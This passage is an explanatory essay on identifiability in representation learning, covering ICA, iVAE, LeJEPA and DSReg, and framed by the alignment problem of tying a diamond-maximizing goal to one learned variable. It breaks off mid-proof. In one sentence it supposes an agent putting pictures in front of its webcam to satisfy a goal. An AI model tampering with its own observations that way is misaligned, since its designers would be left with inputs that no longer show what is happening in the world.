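# Residual symmetry in identifiable representations: which leftover ambiguity prevents a goal from being tied to one variable

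## What is left undetermined when a representation is identifiable, and why does it bear on goals?

In representation learning, a model turns raw data, such as images or text, into a vector of numbers that other programs can use. Identifiability theory studies how far the data determine that vector. Two models can fit the same data perfectly and still encode the same facts differently. The numbers may be in a different order or on a different scale, or each number may blend several facts together. An identifiability theorem gives the full set of differences that remain possible, which is the residual symmetry of the representation. This symmetry matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, because a goal has to refer to something, and a system that learns its own picture of the world encodes that thing somewhere in such a vector.

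### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, gives the standard illustration. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The program has unlimited computing power and meets no other agents like itself, so efficiency and strategy don't matter. Diamond is a convenient target because the amount of it seems easy to define precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If nobody can write down this goal, there is little hope of writing down a more complicated one.

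Arbital distinguishes two ways the attempt can fail. With an unknown substrate, the programmer may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since carbon atoms contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something physicists have yet to find. With an unknown representation, the programmer knows exactly what a diamond is but not where the agent's model of the world stores the count.

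AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that predicts its inputs with every program below a certain length and running time, is a pure case of the representation problem. Each program's output is easy to interpret because it has to match the stream of bits from the agent's webcam. But the program itself may contain an atom-by-atom model of the world in a format that no one specified, and there is no general rule for calculating a number of diamonds from an arbitrary program. Asking for pictures of diamonds does not help, since the agent can put pictures in front of its webcam.

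We can remove this problem by assumption and still have the other one. Arbital describes a variant of AIXI, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, with carbon coded as type 6. The utility function counts type-6 objects bound to four other type-6 objects, so it is clear which objects the goal refers to. But the real universe is quantum-mechanical. The simplest hypothesis in the restricted space that fits the evidence is a gigantic computer made of classical atoms that simulates quantum physics, so the agent ends up trying to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation.

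Identifiability theory bears on the reverse case, in which the physics is settled but the model is unreadable. According to Arbital, this case will probably come up sooner, because a more efficient encoding of diamonds is likely to appear in an agent's computations well before any new physics.

Learning the link between words and things from perception doesn't remove the problem of the unknown representation. A commenter under the article says a serious proposal would learn the link this way, and objects that the whole difficulty is an artifact of the example, since diamonds are so easy to define that they tempt people into the dead end of specifying a world model by hand. This seems right as a criticism of hand-coding, but a link learned from perception still depends on a learned vector. How tightly perception determines that vector is a mathematical question, and some of the answers are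 discouraging.

### Identifiable up to what?

Some notation first. A latent variable is a quantity that helps generate the data without appearing in it, and z is the vector of all d of them. The mixing function f, which the literature on generative models calls the generator, turns z into an observation: x = f(z), possibly with noise. An encoder is a learned function that goes the other way, from x to a representation ẑ. For the diamond maximizer, z₁ might be the amount of diamond in the world, z₂ the amount of graphite, x the webcam image and ẑ the agent's internal state. (That diamond is one of the latents at all is an assumption, and not a safe one.)

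In the classical sense, a model is identifiable when two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 2, σ = 2 give the same chance of heads, and no number of tosses can distinguish them. Because the ambiguity comes from the model, a better estimation method would not remove it.

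Latent variables almost never meet this strict standard, so theorems use a relaxed one. A representation is identifiable up to a class of transformations H if, whenever two fitted models give the same data distribution, some h in H turns one model's code into the other's. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) writes this transformation as f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a, which generates an observation from a latent point with model a, then maps the observation back to a latent point with model b. H contains every such transformation that the model's assumptions permit. If they permit only the identity, the paper calls this strong identifiability. These definitions apply in the limit of infinite data, and identification can only be worse with finite data.

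*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work tended to conflate. Statistical identifiability means that separate training runs produce the same representation up to H. Structural identifiability means that the representation agrees with the latent variables that generated the data. Both definitions allow a tolerance ε, because exact agreement is unrealistic for real networks. The diamond maximizer needs structural identifiability, because a hundred training runs could agree exactly on a coordinate that has little to do with diamond.

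### Without assumptions, almost any scrambling fits

If nothing restricts the mixing function f or the distribution of the latents z, we can replace z with h(z) and f with f ∘ h⁻¹ for any invertible function h. Every observation stays the same because f(h⁻¹(h(z))) = f(z). H then contains every invertible transformation, so identifiability "up to H" is trivial.

The traditional remedy is to require that the latents be statistically independent. This nearly works for linear mixtures, but it fails for Gaussian latents because the density of a standard Gaussian vector depends only on the vector's length, so rotating the latents changes nothing observable. Independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent sources from their mixtures, avoids this problem by requiring non-Gaussian sources.

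Once the mixing may be nonlinear, independence loses most of its force. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the space of mixing functions has no limits there are always infinitely many solutions, and they constructed whole families of them. The basic trick is older. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace it to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Take two observed variables x₁ and x₂, and define a new variable as the rank of x₂ among all the cases that share the same value of x₁:

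g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁).

This rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever value x₁ takes, so it is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, g) therefore qualifies as a pair of independent components, even though x₁ is just a raw observation, such as a single pixel. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes this outcome as absurd, because any observed variable could count as a hidden source if independence were the only criterion. The same construction also works if x₁ is replaced by some other quantity made by scrambling the two observations together.

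The construction depends on the data being independent draws from one fixed distribution. It can fail when the data are time series or come with labels that record the circumstances of each observation, and much of the later theory showing that representations can be identified relies on this.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) stated the result in the form that machine learning researchers now usually cite, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A disentangled representation is, roughly, one in which changing a single latent changes a single coordinate. They proved that for any distribution with a density over d > 1 independent latents, there are infinitely many invertible maps that leave the distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one.

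To follow the proof with numbers, suppose two independent latents are each uniform between 0 and 1, and consider the point (0.5, 0.9).

1. Replace each latent by its rank within its own distribution. For uniform latents the rank equals the value, so the point stays at (0.5, 0.9).
2. Convert each rank to the matching point on a standard bell curve, which gives (0, 1.28).
3. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (−0.91, 0.91). A standard Gaussian vector has the same distribution after a rotation.
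4. Convert back to ranks and then to the original scale, which gives (0.18, 0.82).

If the second latent drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and the first stays fixed, the new code moves from (0.18, 0.82) to (0.5, 0.5), so both of its coordinates change although only one latent did. Across all points, the new code has the same uniform distribution on the square as the old one, and with an adjusted mixing function it generates the same images. The rotation problem therefore arises even when the latents' distribution isn't rotationally symmetric, as a Gaussian can be, and the proof extends it to any independent latents with a density.

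Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets. Random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. Their theorem concerns arbitrary generative models with independent latents (they expect something similar for dependent ones), and real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. The theorem rules out disentangling the factors without such an assumption. For the diamond maximizer, this means that even perfect predictive accuracy does not by itself put diamond at any particular place in ẑ.

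### The classes that theorems leave open

Positive theorems add assumptions to get a smaller class, and the same few classes keep coming up. Each row of the table shows one member of a class. The true state of the world is z = (3, 4), meaning three units of diamond and four of graphite.

| Class | Example | ẑ at z = (3, 4) | What every member preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | (−z₂, z₁) | (−4, 3) | Axes, units, lengths, angles |
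| Permutation with scaling | (2z₂, −5z₁) | (8, −15) | Axes, zero, equal steps along each axis |
| Permutation with elementwise monotone functions | (z₂³, z₁³) | (64, 27) | Axes, order along each axis (possibly reversed) |
| Rotation | (0.6z₁ − 0.8z₂, 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂) | (−1.4, 4.8) | Lengths, angles, straight lines |
| Linear | (z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 2z₂) | (7, 11) | Straight lines, parallels, zero |
| Affine | (z₁ + z₂ + 10, z₁ + 2z₂ − 1) | (17, 10) | Straight lines, parallels |
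| Arbitrary invertible | (z₁ + z₂², z₁ + z₂ + z₂²) | (19, 23) | Only which states differ |

Identifying latent variables up to a signed permutation is about the best a theorem can normally do. Nelson and colleagues point out that there is no reasonable way to order latent variables or assign them signs. For example, a model can code an object's horizontal position from right to left as well as from left to right. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that scale in linear ICA can't be determined either, because multiplying a source by a constant and dividing its column of the mixing matrix by the same constant leaves the data unchanged. In nonlinear ICA, any monotone transformation of a source is also left undetermined. Some nonlinear theorems recover even less than the third row of the table. In the simplest models, they recover only the square of each source, so 3 and −3 have the same code.

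Several of these classes contain others. Every signed permutation is an orthogonal transformation, so it belongs to the rotation class if that class includes reflections, as it usually does. Rotations are linear, linear maps are affine, and affine maps are a special kind of invertible function. Signed permutations are also a special case of permutations with scaling, which are a special case of permutations with monotone functions. The classes can't all be ranked from strong theorems to weak ones, however, because neither rotations nor permutations with scaling contain the other.

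The elementwise class and the affine class each contain maps that the other lacks. The map (z₂³, z₁³) is elementwise but not affine, because equal steps in z₂ from 0 to 1 to 2 produce unequal steps in the first coordinate, from 0 to 1 to 8. The map (z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 2z₂) is affine but not elementwise, because both of its coordinates depend on both latents.

The affine and elementwise classes share exactly the permutations with scaling and shift. An affine map has the form ẑ = Az + b, so coordinate i changes with latent j at the constant rate Aᵢⱼ. If the map is also elementwise, each coordinate depends on only one latent, so each row of A has a single nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, these entries are in different columns. Each coordinate is therefore a constant times a different latent, plus another constant.

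A theorem that identifies a representation up to elementwise transformations is therefore neither stronger nor weaker than one that identifies it up to affine transformations. Which is better depends on what the coordinate is for. Under elementwise ambiguity, some coordinate of ẑ tracks diamond and nothing else, though its scale may be badly distorted. Affine ambiguity preserves straight lines and keeps equal steps equal, but every coordinate that tracks diamond may also track graphite.

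### Four uses of a located concept

Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on the task, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy make this precise. They call a task identifiable if two laboratories that fit equivalent models to the same infinite data, then carry out the task with their latent codes, always get the same output. A weakly identifiable model can therefore be adequate for a task whose output doesn't change under the leftover transformations. One of their examples is testing whether an observed variable is independent of a latent coordinate, because an invertible nonlinear rescaling of the coordinate doesn't affect independence.

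For a goal about diamond, at least four tasks are worth keeping apart.

Reading the value, such as reporting that the world contains three units of diamond, requires the right coordinate or blend, sign, unit and zero. Even a permutation with scaling makes the raw number wrong, as the −15 in the table shows, though someone with a few labelled examples could recalibrate it.

To rank worlds by how much diamond they contain, an agent only needs a coordinate that increases with the amount of diamond. Any increasing transformation of that coordinate, however nonlinear, preserves the ranking, but mixing in another variable can change it. In the linear example, the first coordinate is z₁ + z₂, where z₁ is the amount of diamond. The world (3, 4) scores 7 and the world (5, 1) scores 6, so ranking by this coordinate favours the world with less diamond.

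The scale of a variable matters when an agent maximises its expectation. Two units of diamond for certain is better on average than an even gamble between none and three, by 2 to 1.5. If the amounts are cubed, the gamble is better, by 13.5 to 8, even though cubing never changes the order of two certain outcomes. Affine ambiguity, by contrast, preserves averaging but lets a learned coordinate be a blend of several variables. The average of a blend is the same blend of the averages, so an agent that maximises such a coordinate will average correctly but maximise the blend instead of the amount of diamond.

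Changing the concept alone means altering the amount of diamond in ẑ while holding every other latent fixed, as a planner might do to imagine the world with more diamond and the same graphite. Xi and Bloem-Reddy analyse a similar and common demonstration, in which a researcher adds a fixed amount δ to one latent coordinate and generates the resulting image. Two equivalent models produce the same image for every coordinate, every δ and every starting point only if the map between their latents is a pure translation, which very few identifiability theorems for flexible models guarantee.

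Their standard is probably stricter than a goal requires, because it fixes the size of the change as well as its target. Under elementwise ambiguity, a push on the diamond coordinate changes diamond by an unknown amount and leaves graphite unchanged, which may be good enough. Under linear mixing, a push on one coordinate can change both. In the linear example, raising the first coordinate from 7 to 8 while holding the second at 11 moves the world from (3, 4) to (5, 3), which adds two units of diamond but also unintentionally removes one unit of graphite.

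## Why do some methods stop at a linear mixture while others recover single variables?

The ambiguity that remains under an identifiability theorem depends on what the theorem assumes about the latents and how they produce the data. Xi and Bloem-Reddy found a general rule for deriving this ambiguity from these assumptions, and the rule explains why fairly similar methods can have very different guarantees.

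### Two sets of maps and their overlap

Suppose models a and b generate the same data. The map from a's code to b's, h = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a, must meet two conditions.

1. Two permitted mixing functions must be able to produce it. If the model allows only linear mixing functions, for example, h must be linear.
2. It must turn one permitted latent distribution (model a's) into another (model b's), because otherwise the two models would generate different data.

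Each condition defines a set of maps, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved that the residual symmetry is exactly the intersection of the two sets. Any leftover map h has to meet both conditions, so it lies in the intersection. Every map in the intersection also links some pair of models that generate the same data, because any permitted latent distribution can be combined with any permitted mixing function. The proof assumes that a mixing function never sends two latent points to the same observation, and that noise doesn't hide differences between latent distributions.

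Recovering single variables rather than a linear mixture therefore requires an assumption that removes the mixing maps from at least one of the sets.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, extended the theorem to mixing that is itself random. Randomness introduces a new kind of ambiguity, which they illustrate with a feature that takes the values u and v equally often. In one model, there are two equally likely states, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. In the other, a state with probability 3/4 produces u two-thirds of the time and v otherwise, while a state with probability 1/4 always produces v. Both models predict the same data. But observing v identifies the state under the first model and leaves the two states equally likely under the second, so no relabelling of the states turns one model into the other.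 Squires and Ravikumar exclude such cases by requiring every permitted model to apply a one-to-one function to the latents and then the same noise process, which must not erase differences between distributions. Additive Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance meets this requirement.

### Why ICA needs non-Gaussian sources

Take two independent latents with mean zero and the same variance, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

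u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

If the latents are standard Gaussians, the rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so (u, v) is another pair of independent standard Gaussians.

Now let each latent be uniform between −1 and 1. The possible values of (z₁, z₂) fill a square, and after the rotation they fill a square standing on its corner. When u is 0, v can lie anywhere between −√2 and √2. When u takes its largest value, √2, both latents must equal 1, so v must be 0. The range of v therefore depends on u, and the rotated pair is no longer independent. But u and v are still uncorrelated, so a method that uses only correlations could not distinguish the rotated pair from the original one.

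In linear ICA, the assumption of linear mixing alone leaves the latents ambiguous up to any invertible linear map. Squires and Ravikumar show that requiring the latents to be independent with unit variance reduces this ambiguity to rotations and reflections. They then restate Comon's 1994 theorem that if at most one latent is Gaussian, only relabellings remain. Strictly, sign flips remain too, because −z₁ is as independent and non-Gaussian as z₁. One Gaussian latent is allowed because a rotation is undetectable only when it mixes Gaussian latents with each other.

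Comparing factor analysis, an older linear method, with ICA shows how much the remaining ambiguity depends on the latent distribution. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that factor analysis has the same form as ICA but fixes the latents as standard Gaussians. Rescaling a latent would change its variance, so scale isn't ambiguous, but rotation is. ICA leaves the latent distributions free, so a rescaled source is still permitted, and scale is ambiguous while rotation isn't. Neither method's set of ambiguities contains the other's, even though both methods use the same mixing functions.

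The construction by Locatello and colleagues scrambles two uniform latents without changing their distribution. This is consistent with the ICA result because their map is nonlinear, and linear ICA allows only linear mixing. Once the mixing can be nonlinear, non-Gaussian latents are no longer enough to recover single variables. A photograph is not a linear function of the amounts of diamond and graphite in the scene, because one object can hide another, so linear ICA on pixels wouldn't find the diamond variable.

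### Labelled environments: iVAE's two stages

The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), introduced by Khemakhem and colleagues in 2020, allows nonlinear mixing but requires a label with each observation. For photographs of ore, the label might be the mine or the year. The label changes the distribution of the latents but not the mixing function. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that h must then meet the second condition separately in every environment, so each new environment can remove more maps.

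The latent distributions come from an exponential family:

p(z | u) = m(z) exp(η(u)·T(z) − a(η(u))).

Here T(z) is a list of K functions of the latents, called sufficient statistics. The label u acts only by changing the weights η(u) on these statistics.

In the first stage, we compare environment u₁ with a reference environment u₀. In model a, the log of the ratio between the two densities at a point z is (η_a(u₁) − η_a(u₀))·T_a(z) plus a constant. Model b must have the same ratio at the corresponding point ẑ, because any stretching between the two codes affects both environments equally and cancels out. With K + 1 environments whose weights differ in K independent directions, we get K linear equations, and solving them gives

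T_b(ẑ) = L T_a(z) + c,

where L is an unknown invertible matrix. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that this step needs neither a smooth mixing function nor independent latents. It follows from the exponential form alone.

The relation is affine in the statistics, which is different from being affine in the latents. Its implications depend on the statistics, as the case of independent Gaussian latents shows.

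| What differs between environments | Statistics for each latent | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Means only, with unit variances | z | Rotation and shift |
| Variances only, with zero means | z² | Order, scale and an unreliable sign |
| Both means and variances | z and z² | Order, scale (including sign) and shift |

If only the means change, the statistics are the latents themselves, so the first stage leaves a linear mixture of the latents. Rotating the latents also rotates their means, so we can't detect the rotation unless we know the means in advance.

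If only the variances change, L relates the squares of the true variables to the squares of the learned ones. Squares can't be negative, and together they take every combination of non-negative values, so L can only reorder and rescale them. We therefore recover each z² separately, but not the sign of z. The sign of a learned variable can then carry information about another variable. For example, the code (z₁ × sign of z₂, z₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂) in every such environment. A smooth mixing function would exclude this code, because the code's first variable jumps where z₂ crosses zero.

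If both change, the affine relation is enough to separate the latents. It makes both ẑᵢ and ẑᵢ² weighted sums of the zⱼ and their squares. If ẑᵢ contained a squared term, ẑᵢ² would contain a fourth power, and if ẑᵢ contained both z₁ and z₂, ẑᵢ² would contain the product z₁z₂. The weighted sums include neither kind of term, so each ẑᵢ equals exactly one latent, up to scale and shift.

In this last case, a second stage turns an affine relation into a permutation. For more general statistics, Khemakhem and colleagues add conditions, and according to Xi and Bloem-Reddy, their stronger theorems depend on the mixing function and its inverse being smooth. The assumptions about the world are demanding. Someone has to record the labels, and with d Gaussian latents, more than 2d environments must shift the means and variances in sufficiently different ways. For example, more mines won't help if every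 mine rich in diamond is also rich in graphite in the same proportion.

*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) does not require environment labels. It models the latents as a mixture of several Gaussians, each acting as an unlabelled environment, and the mixing function as finitely many affine pieces, as in a ReLU network. The remaining ambiguity is again affine at first. It shrinks to permutation, scaling and shift under conditions that include diagonal covariances, meaning that the latents are independent within each Gaussian. Two Gaussians generally provide enough variety. However, the boundaries between the mixing function's pieces must leave separate traces in the data, which is hard to check for a real scene. Wu describes the approach as replacing one set of assumptions with another.

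Xi and Bloem-Reddy remove even the permutation by fixing the latent distributions in enough environments before fitting the mixing function. Suppose we fix the means in three environments at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with unit variances. Any rotation would move the last two means, so everyone who fits this model gets the same code, which makes it statistically identifiable. The method does not guarantee structural identifiability, because that code need not have diamond on its first axis. If the true means are (0, 0), (√2, √2) and (−√2, √2), the model still fits perfectly, but everyone's first coordinate is (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

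### LeJEPA: Gaussian latents up to a rotation

ICA and iVAE both fit a model of how latents generate data, but many newer encoders do not. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder to give related observations, such as consecutive video frames, similar representations, without reconstructing the frames. An encoder can satisfy this objective trivially by giving every frame the same representation. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prevents this by pushing the distribution of representations towards a standard Gaussian.

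Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), worked out what this training determines in an idealised Gaussian world. The world has n independent latents, each with a standard normal distribution. Two related observations come from latents z and z′, where

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η.

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of each latent persists from one observation to the next. The mixing function can be highly nonlinear. If h(z) is the code that the encoder ends up giving to latents z, training minimises

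L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

among codes with a standard Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues proved that L(h) is never below 2(1 − ρ)n, and that it reaches this bound only if h(z) = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q. The best possible encoder therefore recovers the latents up to a rotation or reflection.

The argument has four steps.

1. Every coordinate of the code has variance 1, so the loss equals 2n minus twice the sum of each coordinate's correlation between the two observations. Minimising the loss means maximising these correlations.
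2. Any coordinate with mean zero splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The Hermite polynomials, a standard set of building blocks for functions of Gaussian variables, provide this split. A part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ between the two observations.
3. If the parts account for shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of the coordinate's variance, its correlation is w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …. Since ρ is below 1, this is at most ρ, and it equals ρ only when the coordinate is entirely linear.
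4. A linear code whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance is an orthogonal transformation of the latents.

With ρ = 0.9, a coordinate equal to z₁ adds 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 to the loss. The quadratic coordinate (z₁² − 1)/√2 adds 2(1 − 0.81) = 0.38, so training eliminates it. The mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also adds 0.2. LeJEPA's loss therefore penalises nonlinear coordinates but does not favour a single variable over a linear mixture.

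Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. In a world where the latents are independent, keep the same distribution from one observation to the next, and change by additive noise, every optimal code is linear only if the latents are Gaussian. For other distributions, the most persistent function of a latent is still monotone but curved. It would be a straight line only if the slope of the log density were linear, which is true only for a Gaussian.

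LeJEPA needs Gaussian latents, which ICA has to exclude. ICA assumes that the mixing is linear and uses the non-Gaussian shape of the sources to separate them. LeJEPA has to undo an unknown nonlinear mixing. Gaussian latents allow it to remove the nonlinearity, but rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, so LeJEPA can't determine the rotation that remains.

In practice, training never reaches the exact minimum. If the code's covariance is exactly the identity and the loss exceeds its minimum by δ, the code is close to some rotation of the true latents. The mean squared distance between them, summed over all coordinates, is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. For ρ = 0.99 and the same δ, D is about 0.91 and the bound is about 1.7. The bound is weaker at the higher ρ because the two observations are nearly identical,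 so a nonlinear code raises the loss only slightly.

In simulations with Gaussian latents, Klindt and colleagues varied the number of latents from 2 to 1,024. At every size, the best linear readout from the code explained more than 99.9 per cent of the latents' variance, both for LeJEPA's regulariser and for VICReg, which controls only variances and covariances. A third method, InfoNCE, did worse in high dimensions. These results confirm the theorem when its assumptions hold and the encoder's architecture matches the simulated mixing function. However, they measure only linear recovery, so the score can be just as high when each coordinate of the code mixes many latents as when it tracks a single one.

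Real latents may not be Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that a Gaussian adds the least structure for a given mean and covariance. They also note that quantities relevant to a task are often sums of many small ones, and that such sums tend towards a Gaussian. The amount of diamond in a scene is a poor candidate, since it can't be negative and is zero in almost every scene. It is also unlikely to be independent of the amount of graphite, as both are forms of carbon.

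### DSReg: telling latents apart by what they affect

If a code has an isotropic Gaussian distribution, all its rotations have the same distribution, so no statistic of the code can identify the right rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt et al., 2026) gets the missing information from the mixing function instead. It defines a latent's dependency footprint as the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that the latent affects. An observed variable x_r belongs to the footprint of zᵢ if ∂x_r/∂zᵢ is nonzero on a set of states with positive probability.

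Suppose diamond affects pixels 1 and 2, and graphite affects pixels 2 and 3, so their footprints have four entries in total. After a 45-degree rotation, changing either new coordinate changes both diamond and graphite, so each coordinate affects all three pixels and the total rises to six. DSReg takes a finished LeJEPA representation and searches for the rotation whose footprints have the fewest entries in total.

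Under two conditions, Zheng and colleagues proved that every such rotation recovers the latents up to a signed permutation.

The first condition is that no two latents have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. If two latents have the same footprint, rotating them into each other doesn't change the count, so DSReg can't separate them.

The second condition rules out cancellation. For each pixel, no weighted sum of its derivatives with respect to the latents that affect it may be zero in every state, unless all the weights are zero.

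The proof uses the chain rule, by which the derivatives of the pixels with respect to a rotated code are the original derivatives multiplied by an orthogonal matrix. Nothing cancels, so a coordinate that mixes several latents has the union of their footprints. Because the matrix is invertible, we can assign each coordinate a different latent from among those it mixes. Replacing every coordinate with its assigned latent can't increase the total footprint size, since a union is at least as large as any footprint in it. Therefore, for any given rotation, some signed permutation is at least as sparse.

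The last case to rule out is a tie, in which each mixed coordinate's union would be no larger than the footprint of its assigned latent. At least one of the latents in the mixing has a footprint that doesn't strictly contain any of the others' footprints. The coordinate assigned to that latent mixes in at least one other latent, whose footprint would have to fit inside the assigned latent's footprint. Since it can't be strictly smaller, the two footprints would have to be identical, which the first condition forbids. Any real mixing therefore makes the total larger.

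A linear example shows what the no-cancellation condition rules out. Let x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, which gives footprints with three entries in total. In the rotated coordinates u and v, x₁ = √2 u and x₂ = (u − v)/√2. This also gives three entries, so counting entries can't distinguish the true latents from the mixture. The derivatives of x₁ with respect to z₁ and z₂ are both 1, so their difference is zero in every state. Zheng and colleagues give a nonlinear pair with the same footprints, x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂ and x₂ = z₂ + sin z₂. Here the derivatives with respect to z₂ vary, so they no longer cancel in every state. In their simulations, DSReg failed when all the observations were linear, but recovery was good once about a tenth were nonlinear.

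In practice, Zheng and colleagues estimate the derivatives by fitting local linear regressions from the representation to the pixels, then minimise the sum of the derivatives' absolute values as an approximation to counting the nonzero ones. To measure success, they pair each true latent with one learned coordinate and average the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Before DSReg | After DSReg |
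|---|---|---|
| Eight factors, each colouring one part of an image | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Eight objects, each moving along its own lane | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| 3DShapes images, adapted to have Gaussian factors | 0.640 | 0.921 |

In the first two tests, the best linear readout explained about 92 per cent of the variance both before and after, as it should, since a rotation loses no information. Rotations chosen from the code alone, including one by a standard ICA program, left the latents nearly as mixed as before. In a larger synthetic test, the score fell only from 0.853 with 128 latents to 0.821 with 2,048. (The group also reports better control and image editing with the separated variables.)

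The distinct-footprints condition is weaker than earlier conditions of its kind, but pixel data may violate it more often than Zheng and colleagues suggest. They expect few real-world factors to have identical footprints, and they mention lighting as a latent that can affect every pixel without violating the condition. But camera gain, another of their examples, also affects every pixel, and so would the position of any object that can appear anywhere in the frame. A latent's footprint includes every pixel it affects in some state, even rarely, so two freely moving objects both have the whole image as their footprint. The two eight-factor tests avoid identical footprints by giving each factor its own region or lane.

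DSReg also inherits LeJEPA's assumption that the latents are uncorrelated. It searches only rotations of a code with uncorrelated coordinates, and these rotations keep the coordinates uncorrelated. If diamond and graphite are correlated, no such rotation puts diamond on one axis and graphite on another. DSReg still improved recovery when Zheng and colleagues trained on correlated factors, so recovery may worsen gradually as the correlation increases.

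### Other ways to break the symmetry

An intervention can reveal an axis. Suppose we know two unit-variance latents up to a rotation, and some outside process raises the variance of diamond from 1 to 4 without touching graphite. In a representation rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates now have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. The direction in which the variance grew is the diamond axis. Work on causal representation learning uses interventions in this way, including for latents that aren't independent. The method requires an intervention that changes only one latent, which can be hard to find, since a new mining technique that brings up more diamond usually brings up more of everything else.

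Time can also help if the latents change at different speeds. If diamond had a persistence of 0.9 and graphite 0.5, the 45-degree blends u and v would each have a correlation of 0.7 with their own next value and 0.2 with the other's. The true latents have no such cross-correlation, so we could find them by removing it, even though they are Gaussian. In LeJEPA's theorem, every latent has the same persistence ρ, so the cross-correlation is zero for every rotation and can't distinguish the true latents from their blends.

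Classes of objects can differ in which latents they involve. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of sharks and turtles, which share the ocean, but only turtles have shells. The paper proves that comparing two labelled classes separates the concepts unique to one class from all the concepts of the other. With enough variety across classes, every class-dependent concept is recoverable up to a permutation and elementwise transformations. The mixing can be nonlinear, but the concepts must be independent within each class, and the learned model must use no more links between classes and concepts than the true one does. Comparing classes does not help separate a concept from another that it always accompanies.

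Sparse latents break the symmetry because a rotation makes them dense. If each scene contains either diamond or graphite but never both, the data lie on two axes, and a rotated code needs two nonzero coordinates where the true code needs one. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for concepts in neural networks, rely on this idea. Squires and Ravikumar show that, under linear mixing, concepts can be recovered up to permutation and scaling when at most s are active at once and any 2s of their directions are linearly independent. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the second condition, and Squires and Ravikumar cite evidence that different random seeds can give very different concepts.

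Finally, the tasks can be sparse, meaning that each depends on few latents. Suppose one encoder serves several tasks, each with its own linear output layer, or head. If the value of a gem collection is 5z₁ and the number of pencils a factory can make is 2z₂, each head needs one nonzero weight when the code separates diamond from graphite, and two when the code is a 45-degree blend. Training that favours heads with few nonzero weights would favour the separated code. Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) use sparse heads to reduce a linear ambiguity to permutation and scaling. This requires tasks that depend on sufficiently varied combinations of latents. If every task depended only on total carbon, z₁ + z₂, a code with total carbon on one axis would have the sparsest heads, and diamond would stay mixed with graphite.

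## What do deep classifiers and next-token predictors determine about their representations?

Image classifiers and language models learn to predict an answer y, such as an object's class or the next word, from an input x. They have no stated model of latent variables and no target distribution for their codes, so most of the theorems above don't apply to them directly. But nearly all of these models end in the same kind of final layer, whose form can determine the representation just beneath it up to a linear map.

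The network turns the input into a vector f(x) of m numbers, called the embedding, and keeps a second vector g(y) of the same length, called the unembedding, for each possible answer. It scores an answer by the inner product f(x)ᵀg(y), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers y′. In a classifier, g(y) holds the final layer's weights for class y. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is one of a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), and f(x) is the last hidden layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and several contrastive methods all have this form. The well-known word-embedding method word2vec doesn't, because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

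### Equal predictions force a linear map

Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probabilities for every input. The proof by Roeder and colleagues then takes five steps.

1. Pick two answers, a and b, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. Since the models agree on every probability, they agree on this ratio: p′(a | x)/p′(b | x) = p(a | x)/p(b | x).
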